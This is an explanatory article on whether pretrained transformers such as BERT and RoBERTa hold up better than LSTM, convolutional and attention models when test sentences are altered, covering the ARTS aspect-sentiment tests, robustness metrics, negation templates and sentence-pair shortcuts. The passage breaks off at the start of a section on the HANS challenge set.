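# Do pretrained transformers such as BERT hold up better than recurrent and attention-based models when test sentences are changed?

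## The models compared and how a loss of accuracy is measured

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example by marking a restaurant review "positive" or "negative". Researchers normally test a classifier on sentences from the same source as its training data. From 2017 on, many also tested classifiers on altered copies of those sentences, with a word swapped, a clause added or some letters scrambled. Researchers usually call such a deliberate change a perturbation. Classifiers that scored high on the originals often failed on the altered copies.

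The models changed partway through this work. The earlier ones were mostly recurrent, convolutional and attention networks that learned each task from scratch, apart from a ready-made table of word vectors. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) then introduced the best-known pretrained encoder, a network that first learns to predict missing words in a large body of text and then trains on labelled examples of a task, a stage called fine-tuning. BERT and relatives such as RoBERTa beat the earlier models on ordinary tests, but those results do not settle whether they also hold up better when someone changes the sentences.

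Pretrained transformers such as BERT usually hold up better than recurrent and attention-based models when test sentences are changed. Their lead is large for some kinds of change and small for others. It can disappear when all the models have learned the same shortcut from the fine-tuning data, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in that data but is not what makes the answer correct. All of them then do badly on test sentences where the shortcut fails.

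### Word vectors, LSTMs and attention

A neural network works on numbers, so a sentence must first be converted into numbers. Before 2018, models commonly used a lookup table for this. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that methods such as word2vec and GloVe process a large body of text once and store a single vector, or list of numbers, for each word in the vocabulary. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but each word has only one, so "cold" has the same vector in "cold beer" and "cold soup". The first is probably praise and the second a complaint, and the network has to learn the difference from the labelled examples.

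The table also covers only a limited set of words. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced every other word with one "unknown" marker. Under a rule like that, the misspellings "delicous" and "terible" become the same marker.

A recurrent network takes the word vectors in order and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. At word $t$, with word vector $x_t$, the new state is

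$$h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t),$$

where $U$ and $W$ are learned weights and $g$ is a nonlinear function. After the last word, a small classifier turns the final state into a probability for each label. A forty-word review has to fit into that one vector, and the end of the review tends to weigh more in it than the beginning.

Simple recurrent networks struggle when a word depends on another much earlier in the sentence. In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", the plural "were" depends on "flights", five words back, with the singular "airline" in between. Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons for this difficulty. The hidden state has to both serve the current decision and carry information forward. Also, during training, the error signal passes back through one multiplication per word, which often shrinks it to almost nothing before it reaches the early words.

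Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM to deal with this. It adds a second running vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so that a value near 1 lets an entry through and a value near 0 erases it. In the form now standard, all three gates depend on the previous hidden state and the current word:

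$$f_t=\sigma(U_f h_{t-1}+W_f x_t),\quad i_t=\sigma(U_i h_{t-1}+W_i x_t),\quad o_t=\sigma(U_o h_{t-1}+W_o x_t)$$

The network also computes candidate new content, $g_t=\tanh(U_g h_{t-1}+W_g x_t)$, and then updates both vectors:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the updated cell state goes into the hidden state. When $f_t$ stays close to 1, information passes from step to step almost unchanged. A well-trained LSTM can retain information over several hundred steps, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Many systems also run a second LSTM from right to left and join the two final states, so that the result reflects the start of the sentence as well as the end.

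That still leaves one or two vectors to stand for a whole sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues removed this bottleneck for translation. Their network keeps the state $h_j$ for every word of the source sentence, and for each word $i$ of the translation it forms a weighted sum,

$$\text{context}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j .$$

In attention, a small network scores how well source word $j$ matches the current state of the unfinished translation, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. When models were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on English-to-French translation from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and quality no longer fell on long sentences.

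Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, applied attention to reviews that judge several things at once. In "The appetizers are ok, but the service is slow", the sentiment is positive for the food and negative for the service, so the attention weights have to depend on the aspect in question. Other models of the period dropped recurrence. Convolutional networks apply learned filters to short runs of neighbouring words, and memory networks store the word vectors and apply attention to them directly.

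The similarities between these models matter more for the comparison than their differences. In all of them, every layer above the word embeddings, including attention, starts from random weights and learns from the labelled examples of one task, which may be few. For example, in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained nine sentiment models on 3,452 examples from restaurant reviews.

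### What BERT changed

BERT has no running summary. It is a transformer, a network built from layers of self-attention, in which the words of a sentence exchange information with one another directly. In each layer, every word vector produces three new vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight of word $j$ for word $i$ comes from the match between $q_i$ and $k_j$, and the new vector for word $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

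$$\alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{new}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j ,$$

with $d_k$ the length of the key vectors. The sum is the same as in 2014, but now it runs between all pairs of words, in both directions, twelve times in parallel in each of twelve layers. "Flights" and "were" are one step apart, however many words stand between them. And "cold" leaves the network with a different vector in every sentence, because its neighbours have been mixed into it.

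The input differs too. BERT's vocabulary consists of 30,000 subword pieces, so a rare or misspelt word usually breaks up into several known pieces instead of turning into an unknown marker. (Whether the pieces of a misspelt word still resemble the word in any useful way is another matter.)

To pretrain BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces in each passage at random and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. For example, they might give the network "lunch was" followed by a blank, and it would have to assign a high probability to "delicious". Since blanks never occur in real tasks, they replaced only 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank, replaced 10% with a random piece and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained the network to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books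 and Wikipedia, and it needed no human labels.

Fine-tuning adds a single layer that maps a vector of 768 numbers to the task's labels. With three labels, this layer has 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million from pretraining. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts all the weights together, typically in three or four passes over the data and often in under an hour.

ELMo and OpenAI's GPT used pretrained context before BERT did. ELMo, from earlier in 2018, took its word vectors from pretrained LSTMs and fed them into a separate network for each task. GPT was a pretrained transformer that was then fine-tuned, but it used only the preceding words as context for each word. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks with unaltered test sentences, Devlin and colleagues reported average scores of 71.0 for a bidirectional LSTM with ELMo vectors and attention, 75.1 for GPT, 79.6 for the standard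 BERT and 82.1 for a version with 24 layers and 340 million parameters. RoBERTa, from 2019, kept BERT's design but dropped the side task and was pretrained on more text.

BERT and an LSTM differ in architecture, pretraining, size and vocabulary all at once. If the LSTM loses 30 points on an altered test and BERT loses 10, a reader can't tell from those two numbers which difference is responsible. Size alone makes a large difference on unaltered sentences. In a sentence-pair task, Devlin and colleagues got 77.9% accuracy from a three-layer BERT and 86.6% from the largest one, with the same kind of pretraining.

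The amount of training text is a weaker explanation for BERT's robustness than it looks. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, point out that GloVe's vectors come from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT from roughly 3 billion, so in that sense the earlier models had the benefit of far more text. But GloVe keeps only one vector per word, while BERT keeps everything its twelve layers have learned about words in combination. The case for any particular explanation has to rest on the few experiments that change one factor at a time.

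### Changes that keep the answer and changes that reverse it

If the question is what the customer thought of the burgers, the right answer for the review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" is positive. Xing and colleagues change the review to "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", a label-preserving change because the answer is still positive. They also make a label-changing version, "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", for which the right answer is negative.

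A model judging the sentiment about the burgers should keep its answer when the sentence is changed to say the fries are soggy, but change its answer when the sentence is changed to say the burgers are terrible. A classifier that always answers "positive" passes the first test, and one that reacts to any bad word in the sentence passes the second. Calling a model "robust" therefore means very little unless the kind of change is specified.

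Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, show how much the two can differ in a single model. Their program rewrites sentence pairs with a hand-built grammar of English. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice is playing piano" count as a contradiction, and they still do when both are put into the passive. But if they are changed to "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano", the right answer becomes neutral.

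RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 95.28% to 90.99% on passive pairs and from 93.21% to 5.43% on pairs with a change of tense.

RoBERTa seems robust when sentences are made passive, but not when their tense is changed. Both results could occur if the model keeps its answer as long as most of the words stay the same. Li and colleagues suspect something similar, a reliance on shared words, and they also found that the training data had almost no pairs with mismatched tenses. When they added rewritten pairs to the fine-tuning data, accuracy on the tense change rose to 99.10%, although the model may simply have memorised that a future and a past tense together mean "neutral". They tested only BERT and RoBERTa, so the results don't show how an LSTM would have done.

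Label-changing tests also have a weakness, because someone has to supply the new answers. Li and colleagues derived theirs by rule, but the rules have exceptions. For example, "Alice died" does contradict "Alice will be eating". Three experts checked 100 rewritten pairs and agreed with the rule's answer for 92% of the label-preserving changes but only 76% of the label-changing ones. A careful human reader would also lose many points on the label-changing test, though far fewer than 88. Xing and colleagues had people check every altered review. The judges accepted the intended sentiment in about 94% of the laptop reviews and 95% of the restaurant reviews, and annotators corrected the rest.

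### Scoring the damage

Here $a$ is a model's accuracy on the original test and $a'$ is its accuracy after the sentences are changed. The absolute drop is $a-a'$, in percentage points. The relative drop is $(a-a')/a$, the share of the original accuracy that was lost. A study might report $a'$, the absolute drop or the relative drop as its main result, and which model did better can depend on that choice.

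| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy after the change | 60% | 45% |
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 25 points |
| Relative drop | 33% | 36% |

B is more robust when measured by absolute drop in accuracy, but A is more robust by relative drop and by final accuracy. Someone choosing between them would want A, because it is more accurate both before and after the change.

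The absolute drop makes models with low initial accuracy look more robust than they are, because their accuracy has less room to fall. Random guessing, for example, shows no drop on average. The relative drop partly corrects for this, but it is calculated relative to zero accuracy, even though guessing between two equally common labels already gets 50%. On such a test, model B's 45% would be worse than guessing.

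Pretrained encoders such as BERT nearly always start from a higher accuracy. Comparing only absolute drops therefore puts them at a disadvantage, while comparing only final accuracy gives them a lead even where the change hurt both models equally. The only safe practice is to look at $a$ and $a'$ together. A higher starting accuracy also does not guarantee a smaller drop. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it as an explanation for the robustness of pretrained models, since earlier work had found that gains in accuracy do not reliably narrow the gap.

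The disagreement also appears in published results. Xing and colleagues found an average fall across their nine models from 79.77% to 31.62% on restaurant reviews and from 71.60% to 25.23% on laptop reviews. The fall in percentage points was larger on restaurant reviews (48.15 against 46.37), but the relative fall was larger on laptop reviews (64.76% against 60.36%).

Those "after" figures come from a stricter kind of marking, the all-versions score, which is the share of test items for which a model gets the original and every changed version right. (Xing and colleagues call theirs the Aspect Robustness Score.) One slip on any version and the whole item counts as wrong. If a model is right on each version with probability $p$, and its errors on the versions are independent, then with $k$ versions it scores $p^k$. For four versions,

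$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52,\qquad 0.70^4 \approx 0.24 .$$

Changing only the scoring method widens the lead from 15 points per version to 28 and makes the better model look more than twice as good.

Real errors are not independent. If the 85% model makes all its mistakes on the same items in every version, its all-versions score is 85%. If it never makes a mistake on the same item twice, the four 15% error rates add up to 60% and the score is 40%. For the 70% model, the score can range from 0% to 70%. The two ranges overlap, so the model that is less accurate on every version could still have the higher all-versions score.

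The all-versions score is still worth using because it gives no credit to a model that never changes its answer on pairs made up of an original and a label-changing copy. Such a model can be right half the time, since its answer fits one of the two versions, but it scores zero because it never gets both right.

When a study measures a drop by subtracting an all-versions score from an ordinary accuracy, as Xing and colleagues do, part of the drop comes from the altered sentences and part from the marking. In their laptop results, the nine models averaged 43%, 70% and 53% on the three kinds of altered review taken separately, but only 25% on the all-versions score.

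## Sentiment tests: changing what a review says about one aspect

The laptop and restaurant reviews in those averages come from SemEval 2014, a public dataset that labels the opinion of each aspect in a review as positive, negative or neutral. Most research on aspect-level sentiment uses it, but in 83.9% of the laptop test items and 79.6% of the restaurant ones, the reviewer has the same opinion of every aspect in the sentence. A model can therefore correctly label the opinion of the burgers as positive by relying on praise for the fries.

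Xing and colleagues first looked at the few items where the opinion about the target aspect differs from the opinion about every other aspect, so a model can't get the answer right by using the opinion about another aspect. The best of their nine models scored 78.53% on the whole laptop test but 59.32% on 59 such items, and 86.70% on the whole restaurant test but 63.93% on 122 such items. Because these samples are small, they wrote a program to make more.

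### Three edits to one review

The program makes up to three new versions of each review. If the target is the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the first edit reverses the opinion about the burgers ("Terrible burgers, but crispy fries"). The second reverses the opinion about the other aspects, here the fries ("Tasty burgers, but soggy fries"). The third adds new aspects with the opposite opinion ("Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!"). The correct answer for the burgers stays positive in the second and third versions.

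To reverse an opinion, the program looks up antonyms of the opinion word in WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds a negation, so that "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". It then changes "and" to "but" where needed. When it reverses opinions about the other aspects, it also exaggerates any that already disagreed with the opinion about the target, for example by changing "poor" to "extremely poor" for service. For the third edit, it collects opinion phrases from the whole dataset, such as "music is too heavy", and adds one to three of them to the end of the review.

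Two native speakers checked every new sentence for fluency, in addition to the sentiment check described above, and accepted about 92% of them. The most common fault was an antonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when a laptop's "light" weight became "dark". Annotators fixed the rejected sentences with the smallest edit that worked, so garbled sentences are unlikely to explain much of the results below.

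The Aspect Robustness Test Set, or ARTS, has 1,877 laptop items and 3,530 restaurant items, including the originals. The program can add aspects to any review, but it can reverse the sentiment of the target aspect or the other aspects only when it finds opinion words it can reverse. The laptop set has 638 originals, 638 versions with added aspects, 466 with the target reversed and only 135 with the other aspects reversed. The restaurant figures, in the same order, are 1,120, 1,120, 846 and 444. An item therefore needs between two and four correct answers to count as correct in the Aspect Robustness Score, depending on the review.

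### Nine models on the altered reviews

Five of the nine are earlier models. TD-LSTM runs one LSTM from the start of the sentence to the target and another from the end back to the target. AttLSTM is Wang and colleagues' LSTM with attention. GatedCNN is a convolutional network in which the aspect controls which features pass through, and MemNet is a memory network that applies attention according to the aspect. GCN passes information between words along the sentence's grammatical links, then masks out everything except the aspect.

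The other four models use BERT. Plain BERT takes the aspect and the sentence together as input. BERT-PT does the same after extra pretraining on Amazon laptop reviews and Yelp reviews. CapsBERT feeds BERT's output into a capsule network. BERT-Sent serves as a control and receives only the sentence.

| Model | Laptop, original | Laptop, all versions | Restaurant, original | Restaurant, all versions |
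|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 64.42 | 16.93 | 75.18 | 21.52 |
| GatedCNN | 65.67 | 10.34 | 76.96 | 13.12 |
| AttLSTM | 67.55 | 9.87 | 75.98 | 14.64 |
| TD-LSTM | 68.03 | 22.57 | 78.12 | 30.18 |
| GCN | 72.41 | 19.91 | 77.86 | 24.73 |
| BERT-Sent | 73.04 | 17.40 | 80.62 | 10.89 |
| CapsBERT | 77.12 | 25.86 | 83.48 | 55.36 |
| BERT | 77.59 | 50.94 | 83.04 | 54.82 |
| BERT-PT | 78.53 | 53.29 | 86.70 | 59.29 |

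BERT is 5 to 13 points ahead of the five earlier models on unaltered laptop reviews, and 28 to 41 points ahead on the all-versions score. It also has the smallest loss on every measure. It loses about a third of its original accuracy on both laptop and restaurant reviews, while AttLSTM loses 85% of its accuracy on laptops and TD-LSTM, the strongest of the five, loses 61% on restaurants.

Strict marking stretches gaps like these, as the arithmetic of all-versions scores shows. The separate results for each edit are more informative.

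### Where BERT's lead comes from

| Model | Laptop: target reversed | Laptop: others reversed | Laptop: aspects added | Restaurant: target reversed | Restaurant: others reversed | Restaurant: aspects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 28.33 | 79.26 | 56.58 | 27.54 | 73.65 | 60.71 |
| GatedCNN | 24.03 | 78.52 | 45.14 | 23.17 | 72.97 | 54.91 |
| AttLSTM | 27.04 | 75.56 | 39.66 | 28.96 | 61.26 | 52.32 |
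| TD-LSTM | 29.83 | 77.04 | 60.66 | 34.99 | 75.68 | 70.18 |
| GCN | 35.62 | 74.81 | 52.51 | 35.58 | 79.50 | 65.00 |
| BERT-Sent | 59.44 | 42.22 | 34.64 | 44.80 | 57.21 | 30.89 |
| CapsBERT | 57.73 | 49.63 | 45.14 | 71.87 | 74.55 | 77.86 |
| BERT | 65.02 | 71.85 | 71.00 | 63.00 | 83.33 | 79.20 |
| BERT-PT | 60.09 | 83.70 | 75.71 | 72.81 | 81.76 | 80.27 |

Most of BERT's lead comes from reversed targets. It gets 65.02% of them right in laptop reviews, while the five earlier models get between 24% and 36%.

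Those five scores are even worse than they look. AttLSTM was right on 72.96% of the same 466 reviews before the edit. If it had simply repeated every answer, all of those would now be wrong, and it could have scored at most 27.04%. It scored exactly 27.04%. MemNet and GatedCNN are within a point of the same limit. This doesn't prove that the models never changed an answer, but it is about what one would expect if changing "tasty" to "terrible" made almost no difference to them. For BERT the limit is 16.95%, so it must have changed a great many answers. (On restaurants the earlier models do react somewhat. TD-LSTM's limit there is 14.66% and it scored 34.99%.)

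BERT-Sent, the control model, receives no information about which aspect the question concerns, yet it got 59.44% of the reversed laptop targets right, less than six points behind BERT and far ahead of all the earlier models. This is probably because 224 of these 466 reviews mention only one aspect, so reversing the target reverses the sentiment of the whole sentence. Much of BERT's lead on this edit therefore seems to come from reading opinion words correctly, including a "not" or an unusual antonym, and less from matching each opinion to its aspect. On restaurant reviews, which more often mention several aspects, BERT beats BERT-Sent by 18 points, so matching matters more there.

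When the program reverses the sentiment toward the other aspects in laptop reviews, BERT's accuracy is 71.85%, lower than that of all five earlier models. But this subset has only 135 reviews, of which BERT got 97 right, GCN 101 and MemNet 107. Each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so the order could easily be due to chance. On the 444 restaurant reviews with the same edit, BERT is more accurate than all five.

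BERT's drop on the laptop subset is still too large to dismiss. It classified 126 of those 135 reviews correctly before the edit and 29 fewer after it, apparently because it mistook opinions about one aspect, such as the screen, for opinions about another, such as the keyboard. The earlier models did well on this edit partly because they hardly react to edits, which also made them do badly on reversed targets. When only the other aspects change, the right answer stays the same, so a model that hardly reacts keeps most of its accuracy. MemNet lost 3 points on this edit and 44 when the target was reversed.

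The earlier models differ widely in how much they lose when aspects are added. On laptop reviews, TD-LSTM lost 7.37 points, slightly more than BERT's 6.59, while AttLSTM lost 27.89. TD-LSTM's design probably helps. The program always adds the new text at the end of the sentence, and the right-hand LSTM reads from the end back to the target, so the effect of the new text has the most time to fade. Attention can put weight on any word in the sentence, including the added ones.

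Xing and colleagues also combined the two label-preserving edits, reversing the sentiment toward the other aspects and then adding more aspects. On restaurants, BERT kept 76.58% accuracy, GCN 72.52%, TD-LSTM 65.99% and AttLSTM 38.06%. The four-point gap between BERT and GCN is much smaller than the 27-point gap between them when the target aspect's sentiment was reversed. On the 135 laptop reviews, MemNet again scored slightly higher than BERT, 72.59% to 68.15%, and BERT-PT beat both with 78.52%.

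### BERT-Sent, CapsBERT and extra pretraining

BERT-Sent has the largest drop on the all-versions score, 69.73 points on restaurants. It can't do aspect-level sentiment analysis because it takes no account of the aspect. Given "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!", it has to return the same answer for the burgers and for the service. Xing and colleagues included it to show how such a model scores, so its drop isn't evidence that BERT fails at the task.

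BERT-Sent's score on the unaltered restaurant reviews is more surprising. At 80.62%, it beats all five earlier models, even though they are given the aspect and it is not, and it is only 2.4 points behind BERT. So the ordinary test hardly measures whether a model can tell one aspect from another. On laptop reviews, BERT-Sent even beats three of the five on the all-versions score.

CapsBERT matches plain BERT on altered restaurant reviews, but on laptop reviews its score falls from 77.12% to 25.86% when the text is altered. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a component that its designers built by hand for restaurants. The scores for each type of edit fit that explanation, since on laptops CapsBERT's results resemble BERT-Sent's more than BERT's. Evidently, a pretrained encoder can lose its robustness because of the components added on top of it. The ordinary test did not reveal this weakness,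 since CapsBERT scored within half a point of BERT on unaltered laptop reviews.

Extra pretraining on reviews, which produces the model BERT-PT, raised the all-versions score by 2.35 points on laptops and 4.47 on restaurants. Xing and colleagues conclude that this is the most effective way to improve BERT models, but the evidence is weak because the gains were inconsistent. On laptops, BERT-PT did better than BERT when the other aspects changed (by 16 reviews out of 135) and worse when the target aspect changed. On restaurants, it did worse when the other aspects changed and better when the target did. The gains may therefore have little to do with the reviews used in pretraining.

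They also recommend giving the earlier models the target's position in the sentence. TD-LSTM and GCN both use it, and they have the two best all-versions scores of the five in both domains. The other three use aspect-based attention, and two of them also attach an aspect vector to each word. Five models that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish that position information helps, but the results after retraining also suggest that it does.

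### Training on altered reviews

Since the program can edit any review with marked opinion words, Xing and colleagues applied it to the training data too. They added the altered reviews to the originals, retrained every model and measured the all-versions score.

| Model | Laptop, before | Laptop, after | Restaurant, before | Restaurant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 16.93 | 31.82 | 21.52 | 37.95 |
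| GatedCNN | 10.34 | 41.85 | 13.12 | 37.50 |
| AttLSTM | 9.87 | 42.63 | 14.64 | 48.66 |
| TD-LSTM | 22.57 | 54.86 | 30.18 | 62.76 |
| GCN | 19.91 | 56.43 | 24.73 | 61.52 |
| BERT-Sent | 17.40 | 53.92 | 10.89 | 45.80 |
| CapsBERT | 25.86 | 61.23 | 55.36 | 75.80 |
| BERT | 50.94 | 65.67 | 54.82 | 74.82 |
| BERT-PT | 53.29 | 66.93 | 59.29 | 74.64 |

Training on altered reviews cuts BERT's lead over TD-LSTM on restaurant reviews from 25 points to 12, and its lead over GCN on laptop reviews from 31 points to 9. TD-LSTM and GCN trained this way also beat a BERT trained only on the original data. So a good part of BERT's lead over these two reflects what the training examples happened to contain. That isn't true of MemNet, which was 33 points behind BERT on restaurant reviews before this training and 37 behind afterwards.

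The extra examples also repaired most of CapsBERT's trouble with laptops, and they wiped out BERT-PT's advantage over BERT on restaurants.

However, BERT-Sent also rose, from 17.40% to 53.92% on laptops, even though it doesn't receive the aspect and so can't have learned to match opinions to aspects. It may instead have learned patterns in the program's edits. For example, the phrases that the program appends to a review always express the opposite of the opinion about the target, so a model could answer correctly by reversing the sentiment of whatever comes after the last "but". The other models could do the same, so some of their improvement may have nothing to do with aspects.

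A second experiment avoids this problem. Xing and colleagues trained the models on MAMS, a collection of real restaurant reviews in which every sentence has at least two aspects with different opinions, and tested them on the altered SemEval restaurant reviews. BERT-Sent's score rose only slightly, from 10.89% to 12.95%, as expected if the training data contains no such giveaway. BERT rose from 54.82% to 62.77%, TD-LSTM from 30.18% to 41.60% and GCN from 24.73% to 46.51%. BERT's lead over GCN fell from 30 points to 16, and its lead over TD-LSTM from 25 to 21. These smaller changes are probably a better guide to how much the training data matters.

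### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

In the ARTS comparison, BERT started with higher accuracy than the earlier models. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, compared models that started with similar accuracy. They used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and trained 20 small networks of each of four types (fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and self-attention), each with about 40,000 parameters. Each type averaged between 89.6% and 91.0% accuracy on the ordinary test, and a fine-tuned BERT got 90%.

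Other test sentences came from templates, with the gaps filled from word lists. A negation template produces sentences such as "It is false that this horror movie is very good", which is negative. Mixed-sentiment sentences combine a bad plot with a good movie, or good acting with a bad movie. One sarcasm template is a request that the reader throw the film into the ocean.

| Accuracy on template sentences | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Self-attention | BERT |
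|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 79.3 |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 69.7 |
| Sarcasm | 51.4 | 46.8 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 84.5 |

The small networks score around 50%, the level of guessing, and fall below it on negation, as a model would if it relied on "good" and "bad" and missed the words that reverse them. Models with equal scores on the ordinary test differ by more than 30 points on negation.

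La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested the models on difficult sentences that other researchers had collected, some of them from outside film reviews. On these, BERT beat the fully connected networks only on negation, by 85.5% to 63.0%. It scored lower than they did on mixed sentiment, 60.2% to 69.8%, and about the same on sarcasm, at around 71%. The templates may therefore have exaggerated BERT's leads on mixed sentiment and sarcasm. This is a particular concern for sarcasm, because both of the published example templates are negative and a model inclined to answer "negative" would do well on them.

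They suspect that BERT's advantage comes mostly from pretraining, not from its depth or attention layers. To check this, they trained a very deep LSTM, which reached 90% on SST-2 but only 57.9% on negation. On mixed sentiment, however, it scored 66.8%, close to BERT's template score and above BERT's score on the collected sentences. They ran BERT only once because of the cost, so the smaller differences here deserve little weight.

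Additional training helped some of the small networks. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added collected examples of negation to the training data, the LSTMs rose from 47.7% to 63.9% on the negation templates and the self-attention networks rose from 47.9% to 59.5%. The fully connected and convolutional networks hardly improved. Repeating the added examples 500 times had no effect, 750 times helped, and 1,000 times or more hurt performance.

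Even with extra examples of negation, the LSTMs scored well below a BERT trained without them. On ARTS, by contrast, TD-LSTM trained on altered reviews scored higher than the BERT trained only on original reviews. The source of the examples may explain some of the difference. Xing and colleagues used the same program to alter both the training and the test reviews, whereas La Malfa and Kwiatkowska took training examples from one collection and tested on sentences of another kind.

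### Later results on the altered reviews

RoBERTa does better on ARTS than BERT, but not by a wide margin. In *DINER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrained both models and got all-versions scores of 56.27% for RoBERTa and 49.53% for BERT on laptops, and 59.96% and 57.86% on restaurants. RoBERTa correctly classified 85.93% of the 135 laptop reviews that were difficult for BERT, more than any earlier model. It was still weakest on reversed targets, scoring 62.45% on laptops and 64.06% on restaurants.

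Wu and colleagues point to another shortcut in the SemEval data. More than half of the aspects appear with only one label, so a model can often predict the label from the aspect's name. Their method trains side branches that receive only the aspect or only the review, then corrects the final prediction for what those branches would have predicted. It raised RoBERTa's all-versions score to 59.40% on laptops and 64.02% on restaurants. The gain is modest compared with that from training on altered reviews, but the method has the advantage of not using any edits in training.

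They also tested a large language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which answered from a prompt without fine-tuning. When each restaurant review, original or altered, was counted separately, it got 79.21% right and RoBERTa got 79.26%. On the all-versions score, where one mistake is enough to fail an item, it got 45.01%, 15 points less than RoBERTa. The two models made about the same number of mistakes, but gpt-3.5-turbo's were spread over more items, so the all-versions score alone makes it look far worse at reading altered reviews.

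The prompt also affects scores a great deal. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested an older GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, on the same three kinds of edit. They made the edits with *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit that generates altered test sentences for many language tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with scores on ARTS. On restaurant reviews with a reversed target, the model got 54.60% with no examples in the prompt and 70.68% with three. A fine-tuned BERT with the aspect in its input got 64.70%. On restaurant reviews with added aspects, text-davinci-003 averaged 55.25% over three prompts without examples, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With three examples, it averaged 89.47%.

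HAABSA++ combines a hand-built store of knowledge about restaurants with a neural network that applies several layers of attention to word vectors from BERT, which isn't fine-tuned on the task. *Enhancing the Aspect Robustness Score of the HAABSA++ Model Using Adversarial Training* (Agha, Frasincar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network alone got an all-versions score of 31.5% on the 2014 restaurant reviews. TD-LSTM, which uses one fixed vector per word, scored 30.2%, and the fine-tuned BERT scored 54.8%. Agha and colleagues suggest that the network's score is low because its BERT isn't fine-tuned. If so, vectors that depend on context aren't enough to make a model robust, although HAABSA++ also differs from the fine-tuned BERT in other ways.

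Training on altered reviews raised the same network's score to 66.2%. Agha and colleagues also made altered versions of the SemEval restaurant reviews from 2015 and 2016, and measured how this training affected ordinary accuracy, which Xing and colleagues did not report. On the 2016 reviews, the all-versions score rose from 30.5% to 70.9%, while accuracy on the original test fell from 86.7% to 83.3%. On the 2015 reviews, accuracy on the original test fell by only half a point.

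The gpt-3.5-turbo scores from 2024 appear to be the latest for a large language model on ARTS itself, and they are a poor guide to current models. The closest recent comparison is *FLUKE* (2025), which measures how often various edits disrupt a model's answers on a general sentiment task. For edits to the sentiment of the text, the rate was 19% for BERT, 14% for GPT-4o, 11% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. The 95% intervals for BERT (12.5% to 27.8%) and GPT-5 (6.3% to 18.6%) overlap, so even that gap is uncertain.

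Small encoders remain competitive on the aspect task. In *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026), an encoder with 395 million parameters beat models with 405 billion on most benchmarks. But a model can score high on an ordinary aspect benchmark with almost no ability to tell the aspects apart, as BERT-Sent did when it scored 80.62% on the original restaurant reviews.

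## Sentence-pair tests: same words, different meaning

Models that compare two sentences can also score well just by checking how many words the sentences share. Two common tasks of this kind are natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from the other) and paraphrase identification (deciding whether the two sentences mean the same thing).

The usual training sets for inference are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs based on photo captions, and MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from many kinds of writing. In both, crowd workers wrote a second sentence to go with one they were given. For paraphrases, researchers often use Quora Question Pairs, which has 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora.

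McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI's training data for pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and didn't in 261, so a model that always answers "follows" on such pairs is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, only the first sentence has a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those with a separate rule about "not" without giving up the shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found the same bias in Quora's pairs, where about 1,000 pairs had exactly the same words and 80% of those were paraphrases.

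### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a challenge set, meaning a test set on which a model that relies on a particular shortcut gets the answers wrong. It is called HANS and covers three shortcuts, or heuristics:

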